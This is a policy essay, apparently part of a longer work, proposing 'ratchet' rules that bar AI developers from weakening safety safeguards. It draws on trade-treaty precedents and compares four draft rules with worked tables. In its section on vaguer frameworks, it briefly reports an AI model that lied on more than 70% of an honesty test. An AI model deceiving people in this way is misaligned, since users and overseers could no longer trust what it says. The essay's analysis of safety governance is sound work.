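One remedy is to reward developers for accepting the lock. Paraguay proposed a similar reward for governments in trade in services (*Autonomous Liberalization of Services*, WTO, 2002). It worried that governments would postpone useful reforms so they could trade them for concessions later. Under its plan, a government that had opened a market on its own would receive credit in the next negotiations, provided it made the opening binding. Hong Kong also argued in a WTO paper that voluntary opening deserved recognition and should not reduce a government's bargaining power.

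Paraguay suggested scoring each reform on the size of the sector, the severity of the barrier removed, the type of service and how firms supplied it, with up to 100 points for each. It thought an exact formula was nearly impossible. Scoring AI safeguards would be harder still, because they have no equivalent of a sector's share of national income. A simpler scheme might let a developer register an extra safeguard as binding in return for fewer routine audits. Some developers would get fewer audits for safeguards they already planned, but they could no longer drop those safeguards.

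### Keeping safeguards unpublished

If a ratchet applied only to safeguards that a developer announced, the developer could avoid it by saying nothing. That would harm everyone else because, as *AI companies' commitments* argues, a company that announces a good safety measure draws attention to it and makes other companies more likely to adopt it.

Treaties offer little direct evidence of this response, because a government normally has to publish a law that opens a market. The closest parallel is the letter from Vietnam's trade ministry, which gave licensing officials a reason to refuse generous terms to individual companies, and such refusals would not appear in any public record.

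Drafters could respond by applying the rule to the safeguards a developer uses, whether or not it has announced them. Each developer could give an auditor or regulator a confidential list of the safeguards used for every release. This would work best for measures that leave records, such as outside testing, and less well for filters, since even Anthropic did not know for eleven months that its filters were off on the contractor platforms.

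Someone also has to keep the old documents. Zhu found nine cases in which companies had changed a file without giving it a new version label, although only two changes were material. Anthropic had also withdrawn three earlier versions of the framework it uses for legal compliance, so readers could not check its list of changes against those versions. The EU's AI Office already receives each framework update within five business days and could keep an archive.

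Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. A ratchet would be hard to enforce without such a list, although the list alone would not stop a developer from weakening a promise. California's requirement to publish a reason for a change has not been enough so far. Under Zhu's strict test, readers could not identify 60% of changes in revisions completed before the law took effect in January 2026, and 67% in those completed afterwards. With only eight revisions to compare, the increase could be chance.

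### Calling everything a pilot

A developer could also label each new safeguard a trial. The treaty clause does not allow for trials, which is one reason Vietnam negotiated its three-year exception. Anthropic kept a similar option in its ASL-3 decision by reserving the right to remove the protections.

Trials are useful, and a rule that banned them would deter the experiments it is meant to encourage. But if a developer could extend a trial indefinitely, the ratchet would never apply.

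The rule could therefore allow one trial of each safeguard, with an end date announced at the start. If the developer kept the safeguard after that date, it would become binding. Vietnam's period ran from a single date for all measures, but here the period for each safeguard should start when the developer adopts it. The rule would also have to treat a slightly altered safeguard as the same one, or a developer could start a new trial every year.

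### Writing vaguer frameworks

A company that fears its promises will be locked in can make them less specific. This might work. In the Newfoundland dispute, the oil companies' plans contained no spending figure, and the arbitrators could not agree on what the plans required. In Mexico, the listed oil laws left so much to officials' discretion that the government could stop auctioning contracts without amending any of those laws.

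AI companies already write this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies and found that most used conditional phrases for critical commitments and left final decisions to their own executives. The Midas Project describes the framework Anthropic wrote for California's law as much thinner than its voluntary policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. A ratchet that applied only to legally required frameworks would give other companies more reason to keep a separate voluntary policy.

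Legislators could respond by requiring developers to state some safety measures as numbers, such as the weeks of outside testing or the share of conversations they monitor. But developers can still dispute what a number covers. The Midas Project reports that xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not cover such models. A later model scored 49%, just under the limit.

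A developer could also test for the required number of weeks without achieving the rule's purpose. Six weeks of testing by two people with limited access may find less than two weeks by a large team that can examine the whole model. To prevent this, the rule would also have to specify the number of testers and their access, and each addition would give the developer another fixed requirement to manage.

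### Where the comparison with treaties fails

Governments accept a ratchet as part of a bargain. Canada, for example, limits its own freedom because its partners limit theirs, and if one of them breaks the agreement, the others can withdraw trade benefits. A developer subject to a safety ratchet would receive no similar commitment from the public, and the public could not use tariffs to penalize a breach.

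A developer bound by a ratchet might have rivals that are not. The main duties under California's law apply only to companies above a certain revenue, and a developer abroad might ignore them. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that some companies' frameworks contain clauses like OpenAI's on matching less careful rivals. Such clauses are the reverse of a ratchet because they let a company weaken its safety measures.

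A ratchet could even discourage a company from copying its rivals' safeguards. If Anthropic matched a competitor's new safeguard, a strict ratchet would require Anthropic to keep it after the competitor had dropped it.

Unlike ownership caps, safeguards also go out of date. A rule that lets foreigners own 40% of an airline means much the same after twenty years. A filter trained on last year's attacks may miss this year's, and six weeks of testing may be too little for a more capable model. A developer could meet its old minimum standard while the danger to the public increased.

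The largest difference is that a treaty ratchet removes restrictions, while a safety ratchet adds duties. A government that has opened a market usually complies by leaving it open, and once it has removed every restriction, the ratchet can require nothing more. A developer has to pay for its safeguards again with every release, and its duties have no natural limit because it could always run another test.

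A ratchet therefore suits some measures better than others. GovAI suggested that Anthropic could promise minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases a model above a certain level of capability. A promise of board approval would be easy to keep and would not become obsolete when attackers changed their methods, whereas a particular filter design might need replacing within months.

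### Four possible drafts

A strict ratchet would copy the treaty formula. Once a developer adopted a safeguard, it could not weaken it for any later release.

A draft based on Vietnam's exception would let the developer return to its original promise after 90 days' notice, except towards people who had already relied on the higher standard. Two airline investors can have different rights, but a model's testing period is the same for every customer, so if one customer could insist on six weeks instead of four, all of them would get six. Instead of keeping the longer period, the developer could offer that customer compensation or the right to end its contract. People who never bought anything from the developer would have no claim, although they might be the ones harmed.

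The third option is to apply a strict ratchet only to measures on a list, such as outside testing and the security of model weights. Developers could experiment freely with everything else. But they would have a reason to put their extra effort into unlisted measures, and whoever drafts the list could leave out something important, as Canada did with sewage.

The last draft would set the floor at the lowest level of the developer's last three releases. If *x*ₜ is the level of a safeguard at release *t*, the next release must satisfy

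*x*ₜ₊₁ ≥ min(*x*ₜ₋₂, *x*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ).

This floor never falls as long as the developer complies, because each new release meets or exceeds it. But it rises only after three releases in a row have exceeded it.

Suppose a developer gives outside experts 2 weeks to test its first model, then 6, 4, 5 and 5 weeks for the next four.

| Release | Weeks of outside testing | Strict floor after this release | Does this release breach the strict floor? | Three-release floor after this release | Does this release breach the three-release floor? |
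|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | No floor yet | None yet | No floor yet |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | No | None yet | No floor yet |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | Yes | 2 | No floor yet |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | Yes | 4 | No |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | Yes | 4 | No |

Under the strict ratchet, the developer breaks the rule three times, although it tests every later model for at least twice as long as the first. It does so only because it tested the second model for six weeks. If it had tested for 2, 4, 4, 5 and 5 weeks, it would have tested less in total and complied every time. The second model may have needed six weeks because it was unusual, but the rule makes six weeks the minimum for every model after it.

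The single high value does not raise the three-release floor. The floor reaches 4 weeks after the fourth release, when the early 2-week value drops out of the calculation, so the sixth model must be tested for at least 4 weeks.

The other drafts treat the cut from 6 weeks to 4 differently.

| Draft | Is the cut at the third release lawful? | How a developer might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ratchet | No | Avoid unusually long tests |
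| Notice and reliance | Yes, after 90 days' notice, except towards customers who relied on 6 weeks | Tell customers less about its testing |
| Listed measures only | No, if outside testing is on the list | Move extra effort to unlisted measures |
| Lowest of the last three releases | Yes | Return to the old level at every third release |

The last response in the table shows a weakness in the rule. A developer that tested for 2, 6, 6, 2, 6 and 6 weeks, and kept repeating that pattern, would keep its floor at 2 forever. Setting the floor at the middle value of the last three releases would prevent this. In the main example, the floor would then be 4 after the third release and 5 after the fourth, and the developer would still comply. But two high values would be enough to raise the floor, so developers would have less time to experiment.

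Any rule based on releases also needs to define a release. In February 2026 Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored far higher than Gemini 3 Pro on a difficult reasoning test. According to the Midas Project, Google said its risk evaluations of the earlier model still applied. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested that the updated mode had been running on a new model. If a company could decide what counts as a release, it could leave out its weakest tests or add several minor releases to keep its floor low. An objective trigger, such as a large improvement on agreed tests, would make this harder.

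The most workable draft is probably a short list of measures with a floor based on three releases. Developers could try a stronger version of a listed measure for two releases and then drop it without needing a separate exception for trials. This rule would prevent fewer retreats than a strict ratchet, but it would give developers much less reason to avoid adopting stronger measures.

### Replacing a safeguard

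Without an exception for substitutes, even a modest floor would eventually keep obsolete measures in place. For example, a developer might want to cut outside testing from four weeks to two because an automated system now finds the same flaws in a day.

The rule could let a developer replace one safety method with another if the developer used both on at least one release and an independent assessor found that the new method protected at least as well against the same danger. The assessor should also look for flaws that only the old method found, since two methods can find the same number of problems but miss different ones. If the new method failed later, the old requirement would apply again.

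The exception should not let a developer weaken protection against one danger in exchange for stronger protection against another. But if every measure had been judged separately, Anthropic would have found it harder to shift effort from limits on outgoing data to broader security, a shift Karnofsky thinks might have been wiser. Judging all measures against theft as a group would allow that shift without letting the company offset weaker security with stronger filters.

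### Exceptions for emergencies

Sometimes a delay would be dangerous. If a released model has a serious flaw, its developer should not have to wait four weeks to replace it with a safer version. An exception for urgent repairs could allow the release immediately and require the developer to run the missing tests afterwards.

An exception for competition is harder to write. Anthropic's policy shows how such an exception can broaden. According to GovAI, the original version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection, which could happen in an ordinary commercial race.

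The temporary suspensions in the OECD codes offer a better model. A developer could suspend its floor for 90 days, for example, if it published the reason and an outside body agreed. The old floor would apply again afterwards.

METR's early advice on these policies, which Karnofsky quotes, would have required a developer to tell its staff, its board and the government that continuing was no longer safe. He now thinks this advice was based on an overestimate of how clearly tests would reveal danger. A developer with test results as inconclusive as Anthropic's could neither honestly declare an emergency nor show that its models were safe. The exception should therefore depend on events that others can verify, such as a rival's release, rather than on the developer's estimate of the total risk.

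### Who would enforce the floor

In the treaty cases, the right to bring a claim mattered more than the wording of the clause. Only a state Attorney General can enforce the present American laws. A safety ratchet enforced the same way could fail if officials had other priorities, as the treaties have so far failed to restrain Mexico.

Customers could have a right to sue, as Mobil did, but most would have suffered no measurable loss from two missing weeks of testing. Competitors would have the expertise and the motive to complain. They might also use complaints to delay a rival's product, so letting them ask a regulator to investigate would be safer than letting them claim damages.

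A dispute over a floor also needs a quick ruling. The Midas Project points out that no independent body can settle disagreements about a framework before a company releases a model. It suggests learning from accounting, where a specialist nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit. A similar body could decide what counts as a release or an adequate substitute.

Developers disagree about how much power such a body should have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares proposals that OpenAI and Anthropic published eight days apart. The evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release. Anthropic proposed tests similar to those for aircraft, with the government able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

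If the only sanction is a fine, its size matters. The Midas Project put Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company took in $1 million, the maximum fine in California, about every half hour. A developer that skipped two weeks of testing could make far more than that by releasing its model early. An order to withdraw the model until outside experts had completed the skipped testing would remove most of the advantage of an early release.
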